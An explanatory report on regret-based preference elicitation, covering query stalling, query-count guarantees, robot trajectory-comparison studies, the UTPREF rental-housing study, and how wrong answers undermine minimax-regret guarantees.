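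The scoring rules give different results if we change the example slightly, so that the Annex is worth 10 only if both workshops are in the morning. A no to the first question now proves that the Hall is the right choice, while a yes leaves the maximum regret at 4.

| Score for the first question | Annex needs matching times | Annex needs two mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed reduction in regret | 0 | 0 |
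| Average reduction in regret | 0 | 2 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0 |

The value of information is zero in the second case because the assistant would book the Hall after either answer. Even after a yes, the Annex is worth only 5 on average. To prevent stalling, Wang and Boutilier proposed scoring a question by its average reduction in regret. An answer that proves the current choice right adds to this score, so the assistant asks the first question, and after a yes it has good reason to ask the second. But this remedy doesn't help in the first case, where neither answer changes the regret.

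Sometimes a better question solves the problem. Either "Do you want both workshops at the same time of day?" or "Annex or Hall?" settles the booking at once. But comparisons of whole options can also stall. Suppose exactly one of four plans is worth anything, and the overseer knows which. After comparing two of the plans, the system can't exclude the other two, so the minimax regret doesn't change. It falls only with the third comparison, to zero.

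The general solution is to plan several queries ahead. Viappiani and Boutilier agree that this works better in principle but consider it impractical for all but trivial problems, because the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows too quickly. Their simulations also show that the best next query may not be part of the best sequence. With 81 artificial options, a system that always asked about the best possible pair fell behind a faster heuristic after about 20 queries. In product-configuration problems, two heuristics overtook it after about 30 queries. Finding the best pair among 506 houses took 277 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for the current solution strategy.

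Halving the largest gap cannot stall in this way, because each answer narrows a range whether or not the decision changes. It would eventually reach questions about both workshops, though perhaps after many irrelevant ones. Facts that matter only in combination also appear in Ask2Decide, which tests whether AI agents ask about facts that change the plan.

### Guarantees before and after the answers

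An overseer may want a guarantee in advance of how long the questioning will take. Zilberstein and colleagues, who studied heart transplantation policy, distinguish this *ex ante* guarantee from an *ex post* one, which is available only once the answers are in. Max regret is an *ex post* guarantee, because the system can't use it to work out how many more queries will bring max regret down to an acceptable level.

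They wanted to learn how much weight a person gives to each of six outcomes of an allocation policy, assuming that the policy's value is the weighted sum of its outcomes. They combined two query methods. The first is a cutting-plane method, which keeps every set of weights consistent with the answers so far and takes a central one as its estimate. It then asks the person to compare two outcome profiles that are equally good under this estimate. Either answer rules out part of the remaining space of possible weights. The size of the space left shows how wrong the estimate could be, but nobody can say beforehand how many questions it will take to reach a given accuracy.

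The second method, sieving, does have a limit on the expected number of queries:

1. Build a fine grid of hypothetical outcome profiles, scaled so that a person's favourite profile has the same proportions as their weights. Finding the favourite then reveals the weights.
2. Draw a random sample of profiles and ask enough comparisons to rank them.
3. Discard every profile that, given this ranking, cannot be better than the top one in the sample. On average, at least half of the profiles go.
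4. Repeat until only a few are left, and compare those directly.

For d outcomes and an error of at most ε, the expected number of queries grows no faster than d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε)). In the worst case, any method that relies on comparisons needs at least a number of queries proportional to d × log(1/ε). These bounds assume the weighted sum. If the system can assume only that more of each outcome is better, the number of queries needed to find the best profile may grow exponentially with d.

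The hybrid method asks up to 30 cutting-plane queries and then sieves the remaining profiles, so its query limit is the sieving limit plus 30. In simulations with six outcomes, it needed fewer queries than either method alone. Cutting planes took up to about 50 and sieving took more than 100 at high accuracy, while random queries had not reached the target after 250. Another method, which runs a binary search on one attribute at a time, was about as quick as the hybrid, but the hybrid's error was 30 percent smaller when the simulated answers were noisy.

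The hybrid also needed fewer queries than minimax regret, but the simulation doesn't show which method would find a good policy on a fixed list with the fewest questions. To make the methods comparable, Zilberstein and colleagues calculated regret over all hypothetical profiles instead of a list of available policies. Max regret then equals half the squared distance between the estimated weights and the furthest weights still possible, so it measures general uncertainty, which regret-based elicitation is supposed to avoid targeting.

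### What happened with 26 participants

The researchers then used the hybrid with members of academic communities, 26 of whom finished. More than half of the 26 had doctorates. Each query showed the six outcomes of two policies side by side, and participants could answer that the choice was too close to call. The number of queries ranged from 17 to 74. Another 22 people quit after 8.3 queries on average, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

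Each participant who finished then answered ten random comparisons as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80 percent excluding ties. Accuracy rose to 91.2 percent, with ties included, when the researchers also accepted predictions that missed by no more than 0.1 in value. They also tested language models, giving them the participants' earlier answers and written explanations. Among the 13 participants who had written explanations, the best language model setup predicted 79.2 percent of answers and the weighted sum predicted 82.3 percent.

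The method is supposed to find the weights to within 0.05, but only if people's answers follow a weighted sum. About a quarter of the test answers didn't, either because participants made mistakes or because their preferences are more complicated. Small errors can also add up when the system draws long chains of inferences from a ranking. Zilberstein and colleagues limit these chains to reduce the buildup, but they acknowledge that the original bound on the number of queries doesn't automatically apply to the limited version. The average of about 40 queries therefore comes only from the 26 people tested, and there is no proof that others will need as few.

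The people who left early also show why *ex post* guarantees are useful. A limit on the expected number of queries helps someone plan a survey, but it doesn't help an overseer who stops after eight answers. A system that tracks max regret can recommend an option at that point and state how much worse it could be than the best one, provided the answers were accurate.

### Reusing answers for a new decision

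Low regret on one decision may not predict regret on the next. Suppose each policy is scored from 0 to 1 on survival and on fairness. The overseer weights survival by w and fairness by 1 − w, and the system doesn't know w.

| Decision | First policy (survival, fairness) | Second policy (survival, fairness) | Minimax regret, w unknown | Max regret, w known to within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
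| Next year | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.8 if the system must pick one | 0.08 |

This year the first policy is better on both outcomes, so the system can stop without asking any questions, but it then learns nothing about w. When new policies arrive next year, either choice could leave the overseer 0.8 worse off.

Accurate weights limit how much the system can lose by choosing the wrong policy, whichever policies are available. If the learned weights misjudge the value of any policy by at most ε, the system can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one, each by up to ε. Its choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best. If ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1 on a scale where the ideal profile is worth 1. Researchers have since used robot simulations to test how well learned preferences transfer.

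The two approaches also need different questions. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that when the overseer answers accurately and only one decision matters, the system never has to ask about an unavailable option, because some list of available options is always at least as good a query. But such a list may offer no comparison that would help with next year's policies, which is why Zilberstein and colleagues used hypothetical options.

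However, regret-based elicitation can reuse its answers when the options change, because an overseer's stated preference for one policy over another still restricts w. The old regret figure no longer applies, but the system can recompute it for the new options and ask more questions if it is too high.

An overseer with one decision to make, or little patience, should therefore prefer questions that reduce regret. Learning the overseer's weights is the better goal if they will guide many different decisions, or if the system has to average them with other people's. If each new decision would otherwise take eight more questions, asking 40 questions about the weights first saves questions overall from the sixth decision onward. This holds only while the same outcomes matter, since the system can't infer from weights for survival and fairness how much the overseer cares about patients' quality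 of life.

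## Teaching a robot by comparing trajectories

Few people could give a number for how much they mind a robot passing close to them, but most can watch two movements and say which they prefer. Robotics researchers therefore have the robot show its user two trajectories, which are complete paths through a task, and ask which is better. After several choices, the robot can roughly estimate how this user wants it to drive, carry a cup or cross a building.

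In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) chose the pairs of trajectories by regret. They compared the results directly with those of the information gain method that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Asking Easy Questions*.

### Why different weights give the same path

Both teams describe a path by its features, such as its length or its distance from other cars. The user's cost for a path is a weighted sum of these features. The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the weights. Given a set of weights, its planning software can look for the path with the lowest cost.

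Suppose a delivery robot can cross an office building in three ways. The user wants to minimize w times the minutes taken plus (1 − w) times the number of people the robot passes.

| Path | Minutes | People passed | Cheapest when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 4 | 6 | above 0.6 |
| Corridor | 6 | 3 | between 0.25 and 0.6 |
| Courtyard | 12 | 1 | below 0.25 |

Once the robot knows that w is above 0.6, it gains nothing by finding out whether w is 0.7 or 0.9, because the lobby is the best route either way. Wilde and colleagues saw the same effect in a driving simulator. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and compared each with a simulated user's true weights. Although the errors in the weights were spread evenly, the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, because many different weights led to the same few ways of driving.

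### Choosing the pair

The selection rule looks for two paths that are each best for some plausible weights, and that would each be a bad mistake if the other path's weights were the true ones:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random and compute the best path for each.
2. For every pair of paths P and Q, work out the regret of taking P if Q's weights are right, and the regret of taking Q if P's weights are right. Add the two.
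3. Multiply the sum by the probability of P's weights and the probability of Q's weights, given the answers so far.
4. Show the user the pair with the highest score, then update the probabilities.

Suppose the delivery robot considers only three values of w: 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The best paths for these are the courtyard, the corridor and the lobby. Measuring regret as extra cost, the scores are:

| Pair | Combined regret | Score if all three values are equally likely | Score if their chances are 5, 45 and 50 percent |
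|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby or courtyard | 3.7 + 6.7 = 10.4 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Lobby or corridor | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Corridor or courtyard | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Before it has any answers, the robot asks about the lobby and the courtyard. If earlier answers have made w = 0.1 unlikely, it asks about the lobby and the corridor instead, even though a wrong choice between those two would matter much less.

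The rule resembles the current solution strategy, which also asks about an option and the alternative that could beat it by the most. But the rule never computes minimax regret. After the last question, the robot takes the path that is best for the expected value of the weights. The user gets no upper limit on the possible loss, and the robot has no test for when to stop asking. However, the method tolerates mistakes better because it assumes that each answer has an 85 percent chance of being right. A wrong answer makes the true weights less probable but doesn't rule them out.

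### Three simulated tasks

Wilde, Kulić and Smith gave each method ten questions and repeated each experiment 200 times with simulated users. In the simplest task, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and four features describe its driving: heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car. An extended version adds features such as acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car. In the navigation task, a mobile robot crosses a space with 18 areas that a user has marked as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. This task has 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time.

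The study measured two kinds of error. Path error is how much higher the learned path's cost to the user is than the best path's, as a fraction of the best path's cost. Weight error is how much the learned weights differ in direction from the true ones.

| Task | Path error, choosing by regret | Path error, choosing by information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | Lower between questions 2 and 8 | Slightly lower after questions 9 and 10 |
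| Driving, more features | Mean and median close to 0 after 8 questions | Little progress after question 6; median about 0.05 after 10 |
| Navigation, 19 weights | Close to 0 in nearly all runs after 5 questions | Median 0 after 8 questions, but mean still about 0.15 |

On the four-feature task, choosing questions by information gain produced more accurate weights, but the robot drove no better. In navigation, both methods learned the weights equally badly, but choosing questions by regret led to the right path far more reliably. Regan and Boutilier saw the same pattern in 2009, when their faster method left most of the reward uncertainty in place.

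The navigation result is less surprising given that each pair of start and goal had only 5 to 32 candidate paths. Five two-way answers can single out one path among 32, so a method for finding the best path could well finish in about five questions, whereas the information-gain method was used to estimate 19 weights.

The comparison was not quite even in the driving tasks. The questions for information gain came from 500,000 pairs of random paths, many of which no user would want, while those for regret came from pairs of 200 optimal paths. According to a footnote, using the optimal paths for information gain did not change the results, but no figures are given. The largest difference in the study was in navigation, where both methods used the same paths, so a difference in paths can't explain it.

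No real users took part. The simulated ones had random weights, and some of them wanted the car not to follow the road.

### The same paths for every method

A year later, two members of each team worked together on a fairer comparison. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had regret, information gain and random selection all choose from one pool of 200 optimal paths. The task was a driving problem with ten features. Simulated users either picked a path, with "about equal" as a third answer, or moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. The scores show what the learned path was worth to the user as a share of the best path's worth:

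| Answer format | Selection rule | After 5 questions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Regret | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Choice | Information gain | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Choice | Random | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Slider | Regret | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Slider | Information gain | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slider | Random | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Choosing questions by regret worked about as well as choosing them by information gain, with a small early lead for regret when users had a slider. With either method, ten comparisons gave better results than twenty random ones. Changing the answer format helped about as much as changing the selection rule. Ten random slider questions reached 0.96, slightly more than ten choice questions picked by either method.

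When noise was low, the weights learned through regret-based selection predicted a user's answers to random comparisons less well than those learned through random selection. Wilde and colleagues explain that the regret-based method looks only for paths close to the best, so it learns little about how a user would rank two mediocre ones.

They also compared information gain with random selection in a study where 18 people taught a robot arm to serve a drink. After ten slider questions, participants rated the learned movement 4.2 out of 5 on average with information gain and 3.6 with random selection, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They did not test choosing questions by regret with people.

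In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the maximum-regret method for the four-feature driving task, but it performed worse than Wilde, Kulić and Smith had reported in 2020. Lindner's team could not find the cause because the original code had not been released. One known difference is that Lindner's team measured regret as a difference instead of a ratio, because a ratio makes no sense when rewards can be negative.

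### Information about the decision

Lindner and colleagues also built a stronger competitor to the regret method. Among the policies that might be best, their robot finds the two whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals the most about that difference. This corrects the weakness in the flight-booking example, where the assistant asked about the seat because it was maximizing bits of information about the best option. A difference that might be large is more uncertain than one that must be small, so the robot's choice of question reflects the size of the possible loss as well as its uncertainty.

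The paper illustrates the idea with a robot that collects food and can make only four moves. Both of its plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so it needs ratings for only the apple and the corn to choose between them. A method designed to learn the value of every food would require ratings for all four.

On the driving task, this method was only slightly better than plain information gain. The gap was much larger when a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, its regret was 2.4, compared with 13.3 for plain information gain and 11.8 for random selection. Much of the corridor was irrelevant to the decision, and a robot that tried to learn about all of it did no better than one that asked at random. The maximum-regret method could not be used here because it needs comparisons of whole paths.

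*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats two reward functions as the same if they lead to the same behaviour. Its method outperformed plain information gain in a synthetic problem, an assistive-robot simulation and a language task.

These results suggest that fewer questions are needed when each is chosen to help with the decision. Questions can be chosen either by worst-case regret or by how much they would reveal about the difference between the best candidates. Lindner's team ran both methods only on the driving task, which is too easy to show which is better on hard problems.

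### Questions people can answer

A question that is informative in theory is useless if the user can't tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate. If it starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, splitting the range in half means asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and most people would have to guess.

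Their paper shows that information gain avoids such questions without any extra rule, because it can be written as

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the user's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible weights.

If the user chooses at random, both terms equal one bit and the gain is zero. If the robot can't predict the answer but the user is sure of it, the gain is one bit. An older method called volume removal, which tries to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible, lacks the second term. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the user two identical paths gets the highest possible score under that method.

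In a user study comparing information gain with volume removal, fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated ones they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. However, the study didn't measure regret, and volume removal is a weak baseline. In the paper's simulations, simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones.

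Regret produced even easier questions in the 2020 simulations:

| Task | Average chance of a correct answer, regret | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Driving, more features | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Navigation | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Wilde and colleagues attribute this to the large difference in cost between the two paths. But they programmed the simulated users to make fewer mistakes when costs differ more, so a rule that chooses pairs with large differences was bound to do well on this measure. Real people may also struggle for other reasons, such as having to compare two long, complicated movements.

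High regret also doesn't guarantee an easy question. The lobby and the courtyard differ greatly in cost for users with w = 0.1 or w = 0.9, but for a user with w = 0.4 their costs are 5.2 and 5.4. Under the study's model of mistakes, this user would pick the lower-cost one only 55 percent of the time. The rule selects a question that is easy for two hypothetical users, but the real user's w may be somewhere between theirs.

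*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from people. Its robot chooses questions by information gain, but each path in a pair is best for some plausible weights, as in the regret method. The robot also redesigns the scene to bring out the difference, for example by moving objects on a table. Twenty-five participants answered six questions per task and gave this method a median rating for ease of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for random paths in random scenes. The study can't separate the effect of the better paths from that of the redesigned scenes, but it supports the idea that people find it easier to compare paths that someone might want.

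### When the robot should stop

Bıyık and colleagues also give the robot a stopping rule. Each question has a penalty, such as for the user's time, and the robot stops when no question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. They prove that looking further ahead would not change this decision, because if no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either. Once the weights are fixed, one answer doesn't affect another, so waiting to ask a question never increases the information it is expected to provide about the weights.

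This avoids the problem in the workshop-booking example, where two answers were valuable only together. However, the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. The robot may also keep asking about weights that no longer affect its path, when a robot that tracks max regret would have stopped.

### From one scene to the next

Wilde, Kulić and Smith also tested how well a robot's learned behaviour carries over to new scenes. They created 40 simulated users and 200 estimates of each user's weights, then measured how well the error in the original scene predicted the path error in new ones. For the driving tasks, they changed the starting position of the other car.

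| Task | Correlation of path error with error in new scenes | Correlation of weight error with error in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Navigation | None | None |

A robot that drives well in one traffic scene will probably drive well in similar ones, even if its weights are wrong. Weights that were almost exactly right gave the best path in every driving scene, but robots rarely get that close after ten questions.

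Neither measure predicted anything in navigation because the features there are local. A route to the loading bay may not pass the areas that matter on the way to the canteen, so the robot may learn nothing about those areas from it. The features in the driving tasks, such as speed and distance to other cars, matter in every scene.

The test compares two ways of measuring error, regardless of how the questions were chosen. It doesn't show that weights learned by regret transfer better than weights learned by information gain. The poor predictions in the 2021 study are a reason to doubt that the weights learned by regret would transfer better to a new task with different trade-offs.

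### Correcting what earlier teaching missed

All these methods start with little or no knowledge of the user. In practice, a robot has often watched someone demonstrate the task first, and the demonstration can leave it with badly wrong beliefs. A person demonstrating how to carry a knife through a kitchen may concentrate on the hot stove and forget to keep the blade away from people. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter.

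*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem by changing the robot's beliefs before it asks any questions. A statistical check of the demonstrations identifies features that the person taught poorly, and a language model identifies those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It still chooses questions by information gain, but now asks about the poorly taught features because it is most uncertain about them. It can also tell the user which feature to focus on when answering.

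The maximum-regret rule would need the same correction. It multiplies regret by probability, so a robot wrongly confident that distance from people doesn't matter will rarely show a path that keeps well away from them.

In simulations with a robot arm carrying a kitchen utensil or a cup of coffee, the corrected beliefs improved on standard information gain by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of poorly taught features. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after four questions.

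Twelve people then tried the coffee task in four versions: with the corrected beliefs, with the explanation, with both, and with neither. They answered ten questions for each of two poorly taught features. Either change alone significantly improved the reward function the robot learned, by similar amounts, and the two together improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The corrected beliefs had no effect on workload.

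However, participants did not clearly prefer the explanations. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. In simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because users who attended only to that feature gave the robot no information about how to weigh it against the others.

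The user study was also easier than real use would be, because Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features and told all participants to pursue the same four objectives. In the simulations, the robot sometimes put a well-taught feature on the list by mistake, so it discarded good information and needed more questions to recover it.

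## A study with people looking for rental housing

In the robot studies, only simulated users answered questions chosen by regret. A decade earlier, Braziunas and Boutilier had tried the method on 40 people in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (2010). Their program, UTPREF, helped students at the University of Toronto look for rental housing, using minimax regret both to recommend apartments and to choose its questions. They wanted to know whether it would find each student the best or nearly the best apartment, whether people would understand and accept minimax regret, and whether questions that strictly follow decision theory give a more accurate picture of someone's preferences.

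### Values for groups of features

The simplest utility function for an apartment adds up a separate value for each feature, such as rent, distance from campus and parking. This assumes that a parking space is worth the same everywhere. A student with a car may care about it a great deal in a distant suburb and hardly at all next to campus. UTPREF used a more flexible model called generalised additive independence, which adds up values for small groups of features. The features within a group can affect each other's value:

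| Location | Local value |
|---|---|
| Near campus, with parking | 1 |
| Near campus, without parking | 0.9 |
| Distant, with parking | 0.6 |
| Distant, without parking | 0 |

Parking adds 0.1 near campus and 0.6 further out. In every group, the worst combination of features has a local value of 0 and the best has a local value of 1. The model then combines the groups:

utility of an apartment = the sum, over all groups, of the group's scale × the apartment's local value in that group.

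UTPREF described apartments by nine features in seven groups, according to Boutilier's lecture slides, *2534 Lecture 3*. If the location group has a scale of 40, moving from the worst location to the best adds 40 units of utility.

Groups can overlap, which makes it harder to ask meaningful questions. Suppose parking also belongs to a second group with bike storage, because students with a parking space have less need to store a bike. The model might assign an apartment 6 units for location and parking and 4 for parking and bike storage. If it moved 3 units from the second group to the first for every apartment with parking, the figures would become 9 and 1, but no apartment's total would change. The number for one group therefore has no fixed meaning, so a student can't say what that group contributes.

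*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2007) solves this by fixing the features that link one group to another. If a question states that there is no bike storage, the student can compare locations without thinking about the second group. The remaining features can have any values that are the same on both sides of the comparison. The formula also needs a correction to avoid counting the overlap twice.

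### Questions about part of an apartment or all of it

Local questions concern the features in one group, and global questions concern whole apartments. Each kind comes in two forms, a comparison and a bound question. For apartments they might read as follows:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Local comparison | Assume there is no bike storage. With everything else equal, would you prefer a place near campus without parking to a distant one with parking? |
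| Local bound | Assume there is no bike storage. With everything else equal, would you prefer a distant place with parking to a 50–50 gamble between a near one with parking and a distant one without? |
| Global comparison | Would you prefer your current apartment in the best location to your current apartment at the lowest rent? |
| Global bound | Would you prefer your current apartment in the best location to a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best apartment and a 30 percent chance of the worst? |

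A yes to the local bound question means that a distant place with parking has a local value of at least 0.5. But local questions can't show how much location matters compared with rent. For that, the program needs the scale of each group, which is the difference in utility between two whole apartments. One has the group's best features and the other its worst, and both otherwise match a reference apartment, such as the student's current home. With seven groups, the program needs the utilities of at most 14 such apartments.

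Braziunas and Boutilier use local questions where they can because people have trouble comparing options on more than five or six features at a time. Bound questions demand more of the student than comparisons do because they involve probabilities.

### How the program picked the next question

UTPREF used the current solution strategy, which asks about the values that matter most to the recommended option and its strongest rival. For a local bound question at the midpoint of a range, the score is

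score = the group's scale × the value's coefficient × half the width of its range.

The coefficient measures how differently the value counts towards the two apartments' utilities, and it is zero if the value counts equally towards both. Suppose the program recommends a distant apartment with parking but no shared laundry. The rival costs the same and is near campus, with a shared laundry but no parking.

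| Unknown local value | Range | Scale | Coefficient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, with parking | 0.3 to 0.7 | 40 | 1 | 8 |
| Near campus, without parking | 0.6 to 0.9 | 40 | 1 | 6 |
| Shared laundry | 0.2 to 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Rent of $1,100 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Rent has the widest range, but asking about it would not help the program choose between these two apartments. The score therefore avoids the mistake in the hospital robot example, where a reward that cancelled out still ranked second.

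The program scores comparisons in a similar way. In the worst case, the recommended apartment loses 24 units on location (40 × 0.6). If the student prefers its location to the rival's, that loss disappears, so the comparison scores 24, three times as much as the best bound question. But if the values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in their ranges, the student will give that answer only about 4 percent of the time. The score ignores this probability and counts only the benefit of the more helpful answer. In simulation, choosing between local comparisons and local bound questions by score still worked about as well as asking local bound questions alone.

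The simulations covered the car-rental problem and a database of 186 apartments, with 20 random sets of preferences for each. On the car-rental problem, strategies that used local bound questions cut minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Local comparisons alone worked well for about ten questions but less well after that. Only strategies that included global questions reduced regret to zero. The program took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer, which was fast enough to use with people.

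### What the students did

In the UTPREF study, the students searched 100 apartments from a student housing database. The program asked local and global questions and continued until minimax regret reached zero or the student was happy to stop. Afterwards, each student went through the whole database and picked the best ten or so apartments. Braziunas and Boutilier then compared the program's recommendation with the student's list.

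Boutilier reports that the recommended apartment was almost always in the student's top ten. A random pick from 100 apartments would make the top ten about one time in ten. When the recommendation was not the student's first choice, the first choice was usually worth only slightly more to the student.

Students answered between 8 and 40 questions, while the average in the heart-transplant study was about 40. In the rental study, UTPREF had to settle only one decision and students could stop when they liked, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

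Answering the questions took about a third as long as searching the database. This comparison probably overstates the program's advantage, because the program had to find one good apartment while the students had to find about ten. But the students searched second, after the questions had made them think about what they wanted, which may have made their search faster.

### Whether they understood minimax regret

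While the study was under review, *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) described minimax regret as "comprehensible, reasonably intuitive". Students said they were comfortable with the criterion and the questions, and that the search felt efficient. They accepted some types of question more readily than others.

Boutilier's evidence is the students' feedback. Neither the 2009 talk nor the lecture describes a test of whether students understood minimax regret well enough to explain why the program might pass over the most cautious choice, or whether they agreed with doing so. The study gives better evidence that people accept recommendations made by minimax regret than that they understand the criterion, because people can be comfortable with a recommendation without understanding the rule behind it.

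On the third question, Boutilier concluded that purely additive models are "not realistic", but that the methods needed to question people soundly about groups of features are "overkill". A designer could presumably keep distance and parking in one group but leave out instructions such as "assume there is no bike storage". Boutilier does not say how much this would reduce accuracy.

### No comparison with another way of choosing questions

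The study compared the program with searching by hand. Boutilier describes only one rule for choosing questions, the current solution strategy, and mentions no group of students who answered questions chosen at random or by information gain. The study supports the claim that regret-based elicitation works with real people, who make mistakes and lose patience, but it can't show whether choosing questions by regret takes fewer questions than another rule would.

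The number of questions doesn't settle this either. If any of the 100 apartments could be the best and each answer ruled out half of those left, seven yes-or-no questions would be enough to find it. Real questions rarely divide the options so evenly, though some apartments could probably be ruled out without a question because another is better in every respect. Still, 40 questions is far more than seven, and a different rule might have needed fewer. A direct test would give every student the same apartments, model and types of question, and vary only the rule for choosing the next one.

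### Preferences that form during questioning

Regret-based elicitation assumes that the overseer has a fixed utility function before the first question. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reviews research showing that people often work out their preferences only when someone asks. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, while people were still deciding, they came to value the features of the option they eventually chose more highly and those of the options they rejected less.

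The order of the tasks complicates the main UTPREF result, because the students made their own lists after answering up to 40 questions about the same features. If the questions or the recommendation shaped what they wanted, their lists would match the program's recommendation more often than lists made beforehand. Researchers could have tested this by having half the students search first, although searching might shape their preferences too.

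The form of the question can also influence the answer. In an experiment that Boutilier cites in the lecture, business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with numbers above 50 bid 60 to 120 percent more than the others. A bound question also shows the person a number, so it may have a similar effect. Using someone's current home as the reference apartment has a different risk, because people tend to overvalue what they own. In another experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug asked a median of $5.79 for it, while buyers offered $2.25.

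Bound questions also assume that people weigh the chances in a gamble as expected utility theory requires, but *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong evidence from psychology that people may systematically depart from it. Someone who treats an 80 percent chance as if it were 60 percent might prefer an apartment with a utility of 0.7 to a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best one. The program would then wrongly conclude that the apartment's utility is at least 0.8. Max regret doesn't cover errors like this one, because it is a reliable limit only if the answers describe one stable utility function.

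### How much effort people will spend

Pommeranz and colleagues ran three studies on how people like to express preferences. In the first, participants rated, sorted, or gave emotional reactions to either complete holidays or single features such as a beach. They liked methods that required little thought. But when a method let them express themselves more fully, the effort they felt no longer predicted how much they liked it.

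In the second study, people's willingness to give detailed feedback depended on how familiar they were with an item and what they thought of it. They preferred to add detail through emotional feedback rather than a finer rating scale. In the third study, people tried four prototype interfaces and helped design new ones. They found it useful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes were desirable, but did not want to make an effort that seemed unnecessary.

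Choosing questions by regret should help because it avoids many that can't affect the recommendation, but the remaining questions may be unpleasant to answer. Pommeranz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Aloysius and colleagues, in which people were less willing to accept a decision-support system that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. The trade-offs took more effort and caused more inner conflict, so users thought the system was less accurate, even though its recommendations were not necessarily worse. The current solution strategy selects questions about just such trade-offs. The UTPREF students were still comfortable with their questions. They could stop at any time, and most of the features they weighed, such as rent and distance, were probably familiar.

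## When answers are wrong or inconsistent

One wrong answer can make a regret-based system discard the overseer's true utility function. In the first example, plan A was worth somewhere between 4 and 9 and plan B between 5 and 7. Suppose A is really worth 4.5 and B 6, but the overseer misreads the question and says A is worth at least 6.5. The system then recommends A and guarantees a loss of at most 0.5, but the overseer actually loses 1.5.

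Correct answers afterwards can make the guarantee even more misleading. Suppose the system then asks whether B is worth at least 6.5, and the overseer truthfully says no. B now seems to be worth at most 6.5 and A at least 6.5, so the guaranteed limit falls to zero while the real loss stays at 1.5. Asking the overseer to choose directly between the two plans would have corrected the decision, because the overseer would have picked B, but the system has no reason to ask once minimax regret is zero.

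### Why the system doesn't notice

*Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) illustrates the problem using the example of a customer choosing a sandwich. Each sandwich has a flavour score and a price score, where a price score of 10 is the cheapest. The customer gives flavour a weight of 0.9 and price a weight of 0.1, but the system doesn't have these weights.

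| Sandwich | Flavour | Price | Value to this customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Suppose the customer isn't paying attention and says they prefer fish to duck. Only someone with a flavour weight of at most two thirds would prefer fish, so the system rules out every higher weight, including the true one. Its best choice is now cheese, whose strongest rival is ham, so it asks about those two. The customer correctly picks ham, which means the flavour weight is at least one half. Ham is the best sandwich for every weight between one half and two thirds, so the system stops with a minimax regret of zero. The customer gets a sandwich worth 7 when they could have had one worth 9.

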